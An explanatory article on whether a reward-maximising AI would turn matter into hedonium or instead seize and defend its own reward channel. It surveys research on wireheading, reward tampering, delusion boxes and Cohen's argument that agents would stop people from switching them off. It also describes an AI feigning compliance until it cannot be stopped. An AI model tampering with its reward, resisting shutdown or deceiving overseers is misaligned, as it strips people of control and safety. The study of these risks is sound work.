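# Reward maximisation and pleasure maximisation: would a machine that maximises its reward signal turn the universe into hedonium?

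## What reward, pleasure, wireheading and hedonium mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. Hedonium is a hypothetical substance from moral philosophy, consisting of matter and energy arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. Writers on the far future of artificial intelligence sometimes suppose that a sufficiently powerful machine built to maximise its reward would eventually convert every planet and star within reach into hedonium. They reason that reward is the machine's version of pleasure and that more matter would yield more of it. Whether this conclusion follows depends a good deal on what one means by reward, pleasure and maximising.

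### The reinforcement-learning loop

A robot vacuum cleaner could learn from reward as follows. Once a minute, its computer receives readings from a camera and a battery gauge and picks an action, such as driving forward, turning or going back to the charger. The action changes the house a little. A small program then uses a sensor in the dust bin to work out how many grams came in during that minute, and passes this figure, the reward signal, to the learning software. The software adjusts the robot's policy, the rule that turns readings into actions, so that actions with good results become more likely in similar circumstances. Nobody tells the robot which action was correct, so it has to try different ones. It also has to learn from delayed rewards, since driving to a dusty bedroom brings no reward until the robot gets there.

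Because of that delay, the quantity to maximise is a sum. The return, usually written G, adds up the rewards from the present onwards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. Suppose the robot can either collect 4 grams from the hall carpet now, or drive for two minutes and then collect 6 grams from the bedroom, with nothing else to gain in either case. With γ at 0.9 the bedroom is worth 0.9² × 6 = 4.86, which beats the hall. With γ at 0.5 it is worth only 1.5, and the robot does better to stay where it is. (Since a real robot cannot be sure what it will find, it works with the expected return, an average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probability.)

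Discounting also keeps the return finite. Without it, a robot that earned 1 gram a minute for ever and a robot that earned 2 would both have infinite returns, so they could not be ranked by their totals. With γ below 1, the slower robot's return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. Two machines with the same reward signal but different values of γ can therefore differ enormously in how much distant rewards add to their returns. This matters here because a plan to convert galaxies would produce its reward very late.

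### A clean house, a high number and a pleasant feeling

The designer of the vacuum cleaner wanted a clean house, but the robot has no direct access to whether the house is clean. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes mathematically between the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind, and the observed reward, which is the number the scoring system sends to the agent. The two usually match, but if lint jams the dust sensor, the observed reward stays at zero while the house gets cleaner.

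Nothing in the loop refers to felt experience. The reward is a number in a computer's memory, and the equations are the same whether or not the robot feels anything. People who explain reinforcement learning often compare high reward to pleasure and low reward to pain, which is a natural comparison because pleasure seems to play a similar role in animals. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, warned against taking it literally. He knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense, and he saw no reason to believe a machine would find negative points painful. He did not prove that making a computer feel them is impossible.

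A reward-maximiser chooses actions because it expects them to raise its own return. A pleasure-maximiser aims to maximise total pleasure, whichever minds it occurs in. These would be different agents even if reward and pleasure turned out to be the same thing, because the reward-maximiser seeks only the reward that arrives through its own circuits. Pleasure in another mind adds nothing to that reward, but the pleasure-maximiser counts it in full.

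### Training with reward and pursuing reward

Calling a machine a reward-maximiser also means more than saying that engineers used reinforcement learning to build it. If the manufacturer fixes the vacuum cleaner's policy at the factory and deletes the scoring program before shipping, the robot still cleans. Reward shaped it, but there is no longer any reward for it to collect, and it may never have contained anything that represented reward. Its software might choose actions by the dust, by the dark patches on carpets, or by the score it expects. Robots of these three kinds behave alike as long as dust, dark patches and score change together. They behave differently when one of them finds a way to raise the score without touching the dust.

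Technical papers do not always make this distinction. Everitt and colleagues use "RL agent" for any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal, so the agents they study are reward-maximisers by definition. They set aside the possibility that training produces a model with an objective of its own. Some researchers think this is what normally happens, and that training with reward does not by itself make reward the model's objective.

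### Wireheading

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, must be computed by a physical object, such as a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent that pursues its reward signal and has enough access to that object could tamper with it to give itself a high reward, which its designers rarely intend. The reward channel is the whole physical path by which a system computes, stores and delivers the reward. Wireheading means raising the reward signal by interfering with this channel instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure.

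The term "wireheading" is older than the worry about machines. Yampolskiy traces it to experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in the 1950s, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire. A dictionary of hacker slang gives *wirehead* a probable origin in science fiction, where it meant someone addicted to electrical brain stimulation. Both accounts could be right if novelists took the idea from the laboratory. The educational site AISafety.info illustrates the modern sense with an agent that has a counter in its head recording how satisfied it is. Wireheading occurs when something reaches in and turns the counter up.

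An agent could interfere with its reward in two places. One is the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number. The agent could rewrite this program, overwrite its output or, if the designers train the program on human feedback, corrupt that feedback. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which makes the reward function always return the maximum score.

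They also work through a toy case in which an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One multiplier sets the reward for each diamond and another sets the reward for each rock. The designers intend +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The program starts with the wrong values, which are corrected when the agent visits a tile that represents the user. But the multipliers are also tiles, and each switches between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. The agent gets the most observed reward by setting both to +1 and then collecting all the rocks and diamonds. This derivation of the best strategy shows that an agent maximising observed reward has an incentive to set the multipliers this way, but it doesn't show how often trained systems would find or follow that strategy.

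The agent can also leave the reward function's program intact and give it false information. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to that view, like taping little pictures to a camera lens. Its best strategy is to cover all four tiles with fakes and then stand by the goal. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau call the general version of this trick a "delusion box": an enclosure that an agent builds around itself to control everything its reward function receives.

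However, if an agent guides its actions with the same camera that feeds its reward function, faking the camera's images also stops the agent from seeing its surroundings, which it may need to do to keep earning reward. Everitt and colleagues note that this restraint disappears when the reward function has its own sensor.

Writers differ on whether both kinds of interference count as wireheading. Everitt and colleagues mention the word as a name for tampering with the reward function, while Yampolskiy treats the delusion box as an indirect form of wireheading. The broader usage is more convenient for discussing hedonium, because in both cases the reward goes up without the intended task being done.

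Yampolskiy found only two historical examples of wireheading in machines, both from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it inert in the morning, because it had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. On another occasion, a rule appeared that did nothing but search for highly rated rules and add itself to the list of those that had proposed them, so it was credited with nearly every success in the system. The first case involved a change to the standard of evaluation, while the second involved falsifying the records from which Eurisko worked out credit. Eurisko was not a reinforcement learner in the modern sense, and two anecdotes are thin evidence about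 more capable systems.

"Wireheading" can also refer to an AI drugging or stimulating people to make them happy, which probably accounts for some of the confusion between reward and hedonium. AISafety.info distinguishes an AI that wireheads itself from one that wireheads people, for instance by giving them large doses of heroin because somebody told it to make humans happy. The second AI doesn't tamper with its own reward channel. It pursues a crude version of pleasure in other minds, so it is much closer to a pleasure-maximiser than to the agent on the grid.

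### Exploiting a badly written reward

Suppose the vacuum cleaner empties its bin onto the carpet and sucks up the same dust again. The sensor is accurate, the program runs as written, and the reward matches the grams collected, but the designers wrote the wrong rule. Amodei and colleagues describe an office robot that makes messes in order to clean them, and another that is rewarded for using cleaning supplies and so pours bleach down the drain. They use the term "reward hacking" for both these cases and wireheading. Everitt and colleagues use the narrower term "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself.

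*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an exact test for whether a written reward can be exploited in this way, using the example of a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. In this setting, the robot can hack a simplified scoring rule exactly when the rule and the true values rank two sets of clean rooms in strictly opposite orders. Suppose a clean attic is truly worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the rule pays one point per room. The rule ranks the attic and bedroom together (2 points) above the kitchen alone (1 point), although their true values are 2.5 and 3, so the robot can hack it. Small changes in what the designer cares about can decide whether the simplified rule is harmless. If the clean bedroom were truly worth 2, for example, both options would be worth 3 and the reversal would disappear.

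The boundary between a badly written reward rule and wireheading is not always sharp. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes may close its eyes. Everitt and colleagues would ask whether this takes the link between the room and the camera outside its intended range, and they allow that an agent may turn its head. The distinction still matters to designers because they can fix a bad rule by writing a better one, but a better rule does not by itself stop an agent that can replace the rule or forge its inputs.

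### Hedonium, orgasmium and utilitronium

The word "hedonium" comes from Carl Shulman's blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), which discusses hedonistic utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total of pleasure minus pain. Shulman observed that biological life produces both at a very low density compared with what technology might achieve. The Sun's output exceeds the energy that goes into life on Earth by orders of magnitude, and hardware could run conscious software far more efficiently than nervous systems do. Shulman adapted the existing word "computronium", which means matter in its best arrangement for computing. He used "hedonium" for computronium that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for its counterpart for pain. If a civilisation devoted even a modest share of a galaxy to either, the pleasures and pains of humans and animals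 would be a negligible part of the total.

The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry credits Shulman with the term and takes its definition from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the idea into the discussion of AI risk. The concept was already known as "orgasmium". By January 2011, users of the wiki on LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI, were discussing how orgasmium differed from utilitronium. The current LessWrong entry treats hedonium and orgasmium as synonyms for a uniform substance with limited consciousness, in constant supreme bliss. Both this definition and Shulman's require experience, so hardware that feels nothing is not hedonium, however large the reward value in its memory.

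"Utilitronium" is a looser term. The philosopher David Pearce uses it for matter and energy turned into undifferentiated bliss, though he concedes in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) that this prospect appeals to almost no one. LessWrong's user-written wiki entry (2010) defines it as matter optimised for maximum utility, whatever that utility is. By that definition, utilitronium is paperclips for a machine that maximises only paperclips, and probably computronium running very happy minds for a classical utilitarian.

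On that broad definition, a reward-maximiser would also have its own utilitronium, which is whatever arrangement of matter brings it the highest return. The question is whether that arrangement would be hedonium. On one view, a powerful reward-maximiser would fill the universe with pleasure, because maximal reward amounts to pleasure. On another, the machine would seize its own reward channel and use the rest of its resources to guard it, without pursuing anyone's pleasure. Other researchers reject the premise and argue that capable agents trained by reinforcement learning would not aim at the reward signal at all.

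## The case that maximising reward leads to hedonium

The step from reward to hedonium looks short, but it takes five premises:

1. The agent's goal is reward.
2. Reward, in that agent, is pleasure.
3. More pleasure is always better, with no point at which the agent has enough.
4. Pleasure counts wherever it occurs, in the agent or in any other mind.
5. More matter makes more pleasure possible.

Together they imply that a sufficiently powerful agent would use all the matter it could reach to make pleasure. Because matter and energy are limited, it would choose the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per unit of matter and energy, which is hedonium by definition.

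There is some support for each premise. A machine that understood its situation and aimed at the reward number should do at least as well in training as one that aimed at clean floors. If feeling depends on the job a signal does rather than on what carries it, and reward does the same job in a machine as pleasure does in an animal, the machine's reward may feel good to it. The return is a sum, and its formula sets no total beyond which more reward is worthless. The matter now in stars and planets produces almost no pleasure, so turning it into hedonium could greatly increase the total.

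The agent has a less obvious reason to care about pleasure in other minds, which adds nothing to its own reward. It might conclude on reflection that its pleasure is valuable because of how it feels, and that the same feeling is equally valuable elsewhere. Or it might regard new hardware as part of itself, and so count any pleasure in it as its own. Shulman made a similar point in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, remarking that even selfish pleasure-seekers could produce hedonium by turning themselves into it or splitting it off from themselves, though he did not argue that a reinforcement learner would behave like this.

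The gap is easier to see in symbols. The return G adds up one agent's rewards over time. An agent that makes hedonium is maximising a different sum:

P = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … + pₙ

Here p₁ is all the pleasure the first mind ever feels, p₂ is the same for the second mind, and n is the number of minds. Matter is relevant because more hardware can support more minds. To get from G to P, one has to replace reward with pleasure and then add up the pleasure across every mind that exists, but the definition of a reward-maximiser includes neither step.

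### What the agent does if one premise fails

Imagine a machine powerful enough to rebuild the solar system, and suppose that only one of the premises is false.

If the machine's goal is clean floors rather than reward, it builds floors and things to clean them with. Its reward signal may feel wonderful the whole time, but the machine has no reason to produce more of that pleasure, which is a by-product. If the goal is reward but reward is not pleasure, the machine might still fill the solar system with devices that register high reward, provided that it counts reward wherever it occurs. These devices would feel nothing, and the machine would choose whichever kind needed the fewest resources.

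A machine that wants only a limited amount of pleasure could make a warehouse of hedonium and stop, although it might keep building if it were unsure whether it had reached the limit. A machine that cares only about its own pleasure would make one mind as happy as possible, and the rest of the solar system would be useful only for enlarging or protecting that mind. If a single small device could produce the greatest possible bliss, and neither a larger device nor a second copy would add to it, the machine would build that device and have little use for more matter.

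The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, and the premises are probably not independent. The calculation also does not include the chance that hedonium comes about in some other way.

### Telling an AI to maximise happiness

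The LessWrong entry on hedonium mentions a more direct route, in which somebody programs an AI to "maximize happiness" and it tiles the universe with hedonium. This route requires far fewer assumptions. The AI's goal is happiness, so it doesn't matter whether the AI cares about reward or whether its reward feels like anything. The instruction doesn't specify whose happiness, so bliss in a newly built mind counts as much as anyone else's. And "maximise" suggests that no amount is enough. The argument then depends mostly on the factual question of whether more matter yields more happiness.

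Making hedonium instead of a large population of cheerful people would be an example of what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls "perverse instantiation", in which an AI achieves the goal its programmers gave it in a way they neither foresaw nor wanted. John Danaher goes through one of the book's examples in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes, but paralysing everyone's face in a permanent grin is more efficient. If the programmers forbid direct interference with the facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy, it might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Human programmers overlook such methods because their biases and filters stop them from considering anything so strange, and an AI may have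 no such filters.

The idea is old. *Superintelligence 12*, notes for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, compares it to stories about genies and King Midas.

Bostrom accepts that a superintelligent machine might know what its programmers had meant, but argues that its goal would still be to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It might use that knowledge only to behave as they intended until nobody could stop it. Danaher notes that some critics, including Richard Loosemore, think this argument assumes a particular style of AI that nobody has to build. Bostrom was thinking of goals that programmers write out in code, whereas present-day language models learn fairly well what "happiness" means from text before anyone gives them a task. This makes the cruder misreadings less likely, although developers still have to get the model to act on the ordinary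 meaning.

But a better understanding of language would not prevent hedonium if the instruction really were to maximise pleasure. Unlike paralysed grins, which misread what people want from smiles, hedonium is a correct reading of hedonism. Bostrom describes an AI with hedonism as its final goal, which covers the universe in computers running digital minds in states of euphoria. To free hardware for more pleasure, it leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't require, which might include memory, perception and language. It might also replace calculations that it repeats often with stored answers, or have many minds share most of their machinery.

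An AI told to maximise pleasure would judge these savings by its own definition of pleasure. If that definition is slightly off, and counts a mind that runs on stored answers as feeling pleasure when it feels nothing, the AI will fill the universe with machinery that satisfies the definition but has no experiences. Writing pleasure into the goal removes the need for reward to be pleasure, but it still requires a correct definition of pleasure.

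The outcome also depends on how the instruction is worded. If it is "make us happy", digital minds help only if they count as "us". Bostrom imagines the AI uploading people's minds to computers, recording one minute of drugged ecstasy and replaying it endlessly at high speed. If the instruction is "maximise happiness", the happy minds need not be those of existing people. Simulating a particular human brain is unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so he expects that everyone would probably die.

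Bostrom distinguishes an AI whose goal is to maximise its own future reward signal from one that would produce hedonium. As Danaher recounts, the reward-maximiser wireheads and takes over whatever resources help it keep the signal at full strength. Its goal doesn't include bliss in other minds. The claim that a reward-maximiser would produce hedonium therefore confuses the two cases.

### Pleasure per joule

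Any agent that makes hedonium must weigh pleasure against its cost. Shulman's essay treats this as a rate, like miles per gallon. He calls a unit of pleasure a hedon and a unit of pain a dolor. H is the number of hedons that hedonium yields per joule of energy, and D is the number of dolors that dolorium yields per joule. For a hedonistic utilitarian, the value of a colonised galaxy is then approximately

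H × (energy spent on hedonium) − D × (energy spent on dolorium).

Shulman's default guess was that H equals D, even though the worst pains people know seem stronger than the best pleasures. He attributed the difference to evolution. An animal loses far more reproductive success by dying than it gains from a single mating, so pain has to be more forceful. Designers of artificial minds would have no reason to copy this imbalance. A reader objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure might be intrinsically harder to produce. Shulman answered that evolution had linked pain to malfunction and that an artificial mind could lack that link.

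We hardly need the exact value of H to predict what an AI would do. H only has to be above zero and stay roughly constant as the amount of hardware grows, because then twice the energy gives twice the pleasure. This would favour what *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* calls a "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that anybody knows what H measures. He compares measuring it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each. One academic proposal is to define a unit of pleasure as the smallest difference that a subject can notice. But engineers might then build a machine that registers an enormous number of tiny differences, and this might seem to exploit the definition rather than produce more pleasure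 than a person feels. An AI would face the same problem, because it can't maximise a quantity without a rule for counting it, and different rules could lead it to make very different substances.

Knutsson also points out that the largest total of pleasure need not involve the most intense pleasure. Suppose ten joules can run either one mind with a pleasure of 20 or ten minds with a pleasure of 3 each. The ten minds have more pleasure in total, 30 compared with 20. Hedonium might therefore consist of a vast number of mildly contented minds rather than the supreme bliss of the LessWrong definition.

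A commenter on Shulman's essay raised a more practical objection. If many groups compete to colonise space, those that spend their resources on bliss will tend to lose to those that spend them on reproducing. This objection applies less to a single AI with no serious rivals, which most hedonium scenarios assume.

### Whether copied bliss would be real

In the usual picture, hedonium is one happy state copied as many times as the available matter allows. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, argues that the copies might not be happy. He describes a program that keeps a counter called "My_happiness" at its maximum and endlessly repeats the statement that it has ultimate happiness. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same statement would mean that it has ultimate suffering. Nothing inside the program determines which of the two it has. Armstrong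 concludes that the symbols in a mind have meaning only if they are connected to a world.

Armstrong illustrates the connection with several versions of Napoleon: the man himself, artificial versions that deal with a real or simulated battle, and a brain that forms by chance in empty space and happens to have identical thoughts. The man and the artificial versions make predictions that the battle can prove wrong. The chance brain's thoughts correspond to nothing around it, and he regards them as meaningless.

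Hedonium does badly by this standard. Suppose the happy state includes an expectation that life is about to get even better. A real expectation is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, but in a mind that runs the same moment trillions of times it is always right or always wrong. Armstrong thinks this is no longer an expectation. Similarly, unless the program stores and retrieves memories each time it runs, its "memory" is only a label pointing to something elsewhere. And a mind that takes joy in being free to explore cannot explore if other copies of it fill all the space. Designers could fix these faults by giving each mind a richer world and letting it change, but they would then have complex agents who happened to be extremely happy. Armstrong would probably not oppose that outcome, but he would hesitate to call it hedonium.

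One reader replied that this would not prevent hedonium scenarios. If real pleasure takes more machinery than people assume, the reader argued, that only limits how densely an AI can pack pleasure into the universe. The reader also saw no reason the machinery had to be as complex as a human, since an animal might be just as happy. Armstrong answered that the minimum should be above the human level, because the mind also needs a complex enough environment to interact with.

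Even on Armstrong's terms, the reply seems right about the incentive to expand. Suppose each happy mind needs a thousand times as much hardware as a bare happiness loop. The universe could then hold only a thousandth as many minds as loops, but doubling the matter would still double the pleasure. Armstrong makes another point that could be a stronger objection, although he calls it a quibble. Running one program in many places might amount to running it once and playing a recording everywhere else. If so, identical copies add no pleasure, and an AI could increase the total only by making minds that differ from one another. It might still convert the universe, but the hedonium could not be uniform.

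Dreams are an awkward case for the main argument, because a nightmare feels terrible even though nothing in the bedroom corresponds to it. Armstrong could say that the sleeper's concepts got their meaning from waking life, but then a hedonium mind's concepts might get theirs from another mind's past.

### Whether hedonium would be a good outcome

For a hedonistic utilitarian, an AI that fills the universe with hedonium is a success. Pearce calls this a disguised implication of classical utilitarianism, and describes a hypothetical duty to send out self-replicating probes that spread utilitronium through the cosmos. On HedWeb, he describes himself instead as a negative utilitarian, whose priority is to end suffering, and says his ethics would not oblige a superintelligence to obliterate a blissful civilisation to create more bliss.

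Supporters don't think hedonium would be dull. Monotony is bad for people because it bores them, and a mind in constant bliss is never bored. They see a star shining on empty space as a waste, because its energy could have given somebody joy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is not a hedonist, thinks it foolish to dismiss the best possible pleasure as a lab rat on a heroin drip. He writes that it would be "oceanic, titanic, breathtaking" to whoever felt it.

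*Illusionists should try to build hedonium* makes a moderate proposal, which is to make some hedonium if that takes few resources, but not to fill the universe with it or give up much else of value. The proposal relies on illusionism, here meaning the view that experiences are real but have no private, non-physical essence. On this view, a device with the right physical workings would be in pleasure, and there would be nothing further to check. The essay acknowledges that nobody has yet built hedonium or drawn up a plan for doing so.

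The main objection is that a universe full of pleasure might contain nothing that anyone would recognise as a happy life. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* gives the example of a man whose girlfriend has just agreed to marry him. Simulating that moment on a loop would probably take much less computation than simulating the whole relationship each time. Simulating people who interact also takes more computation, because they have to keep track of one another. A thousand people who all know each other form 499,500 pairs, while a thousand people each alone on an island, like Robinson Crusoe, need only trees and rocks. The pleasure that takes the least computation might be one butterfly's delight in a marigold, repeated endlessly.

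A hedonist could reply that pleasure may require a mind with memories and plans, in which case maximising pleasure would produce happy lives after all. According to the essay, the value of the future would then depend on a fact about consciousness that might have been otherwise. Anyone who would reject the butterflies even if they were efficient already thinks that something besides pleasure matters. This doesn't refute a hedonist willing to accept the butterflies, but it makes the position less persuasive.

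Carlsmith also describes Phoebe, a physicist with a loving family, who has signed a notarised refusal to enter an experience machine, which would give her a more pleasant but illusory life. Her neighbour kidnaps her and puts her in one anyway. She feels more pleasure, but he still seems to have done her a terrible wrong. An AI that maximised happiness would have reason to respect such a refusal only if doing so produced more happiness.

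In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests a compromise in which a superintelligence turns almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium and leaves people a small preserve, such as the Milky Way. This would reduce total pleasure only slightly, and many utilitarians and their critics could probably accept it. An AI that simply maximised pleasure would not leave the preserve alone for long, because the Milky Way contains a great deal of matter that could become hedonium.

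## The case that a reward-maximiser would seize and guard its own reward channel

A reward-maximiser might also take over the Milky Way, but it would use the matter to protect its reward signal rather than to produce pleasure. Once it had seized control of the signal and set it to the maximum, it could do better only by making sure the signal stayed there. It could use planets for armour, power supplies and spare parts. On this view, it might rebuild almost the whole universe and leave very little pleasure in it, or none.

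### The delusion box

The theory behind this view starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI can learn any environment that a computer program could generate, but no real computer could run it. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau formalised a similar argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) and asked whether it also applies to agents with other goals.

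Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which is the ordinary world, and a delusion box, which every observation passes through on its way from that world to the agent. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and also writes a program for the box, which can change the observation. At the start the box changes nothing. Nobody tells the agent that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to think the box likely.

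They compare four agents, which differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The sum of its rewards, each between 0 and 1 | Sets its reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching one goal, judged from its observations, as early as possible | Fakes the observations that count as success |
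| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids using it consistently |

The reinforcement learner's choice comes down to a short calculation. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being real, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. If it programs the box to output 1, it expects at least P per step, because it gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes that a world without a box would pay full reward. Using the box is better once

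P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure the box exists, and possibly sooner. With an average of 0.9, the figure is 91 per cent. The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If faking success takes three steps and real success takes ten, it will fake success once it thinks the chance that the box exists is above 1 in 128.

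The knowledge-seeker wrote the delusion box's program, so it would learn almost nothing new from the output and has little reason to use the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a generally intelligent machine. Bill Hibbard proposes a different remedy in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He would define the agent's goal over its model of the world instead of its raw inputs.

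The goal-seeker and the predictor lose sight of the world when they fake their observations, but the reinforcement learner only has to overwrite its reward. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, it can still reason and take in information. It can receive the maximum reward and still watch for threats.

### When the agent can be destroyed

So far the agents risk nothing by using the box, because nothing in the model can hurt them. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's own program inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. They also add a fifth agent, the survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step in which its program is still the original, and 0 otherwise.

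In the worked example, the environment can damage the reinforcement learner only by replacing it with a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. While the original program is running and acting optimally, it sets its reward to 1. Once the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program has survived. The survival agent's utility follows the same rule, so both agents have the same best strategy.

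Ring and Orseau offer most of their claims as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with proofs. They also chose the simpleton so that losing the program means losing all reward. The equivalence holds for an agent that already knows how its environment works, but they think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way.

A survival agent also doesn't have to take over anything. In another of Ring and Orseau's examples, the environment deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action. The agent eventually stops trying that action for good, so it wouldn't find out if the action had become harmless. An agent this cautious might prefer to stay out of sight. Ring and Orseau list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways their goal-seeking agent could reach a state where it can use the box safely, and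 only eliminating threats sounds like conquest.

### Death as zero reward

Whether a reinforcement learner tries to survive can depend on where its designers set zero on the reward scale. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. AIXI can account for death without having a concept of it, because the probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, the missing 0.03 is its estimated chance of dying. Martin and colleagues prove that such an agent values death exactly as it would value a state that gave zero reward forever.

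Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change a reinforcement learner's choices, because every option gains equally. It can change them when one option is death, because a dead agent receives no further rewards. Suppose an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 can either live for ever on a reward of 0.6 per step or die now. Living has a return of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and dying has a return of 0, so the agent chooses to live. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living has a return of −0.4 × 10 = −4. Dying still has a return of 0, so the agent now prefers to die.

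Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain death. If they are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The effect disappears if the designers give death an explicit reward and shift it along with the others. In the example, death would then have a return of −10 and the agent would choose to live.

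The agent's reason to guard its channel therefore depends heavily on the range of its rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a seized channel gives the agent 1 per step and destruction gives it 0, so being destroyed would cause it to lose all its future reward. If rewards run from −1 to 0, a seized channel gives it at most 0, so guarding the channel gets it nothing more than destroying itself would. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem.

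An agent that has to learn about its environment may also come to underestimate its danger. AIXI can never observe its own death, so with each risk it survives, its estimate of the chance of dying tends towards zero, whatever the true chance is. This could weaken its reason to keep adding defences. But the false confidence applies only to the course of action it has followed. An agent that never drops its defences may still believe it needs them, just as one that never jumps off a cliff can still believe the fall would kill it.

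### The magic box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, gives a reason to expect a reward-maximiser to seize power, not just act cautiously. Cohen explained the argument step by step in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

He begins by assuming that the designers have solved what looks like their hardest problem, measuring how good the world is. They have a magic box that displays an accurate measure of this as a number between 0 and 1. They point a camera at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward.

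After a while, the agent has a history of actions and rewards that it can explain with two hypotheses. The reward might be the number on the box or the number the camera records. Cohen calls the first hypothesis distal and the second proximal, because the box is further from the agent than the camera is. The designers want the agent to believe the distal hypothesis, but the history so far fits both equally well.

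The agent can test the distal hypothesis by holding a sheet of paper with a number on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives a reward of 1, which refutes the hypothesis.

A rough calculation shows why the test is worth making. Suppose the agent earns 0.4 per step, has a million steps left, and gives the proximal hypothesis only a 10 per cent chance. If that hypothesis is true, controlling the camera's view would earn it an extra 0.6 per step. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 60,000. If the agent had to forgo ten steps of reward to run the test, it would lose 4.

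From then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees. Holding the sheet of paper in front of the camera does this easily, but people would notice and switch the agent off, so it also has to stop them. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter list other hazards, including asteroids and cosmic rays, and argue that more energy can always reduce the risk to the camera. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around the camera.

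One of the interviewers asked whether the conclusion came from the confusion about the source of reward, or just from the chance that somebody would interfere. Cohen answered that both play a part. The test with the paper changes what the agent would use power for. An agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might also seek power, to make sure nothing went wrong, but it would use that power to raise the number on the box, which by assumption means making the world better.

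The other interviewer suggested that a machine able to deflect comets could more easily edit its own memory to register full reward. Cohen replied that the machine would also have to secure its computer, because people could otherwise shut it down the next day. If he is right, a machine that wireheads may still be harmful, even though it no longer pursues anything its designers wanted.

### Six assumptions

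Cohen defends the argument's assumptions one by one in an essay called *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what new information is worth.
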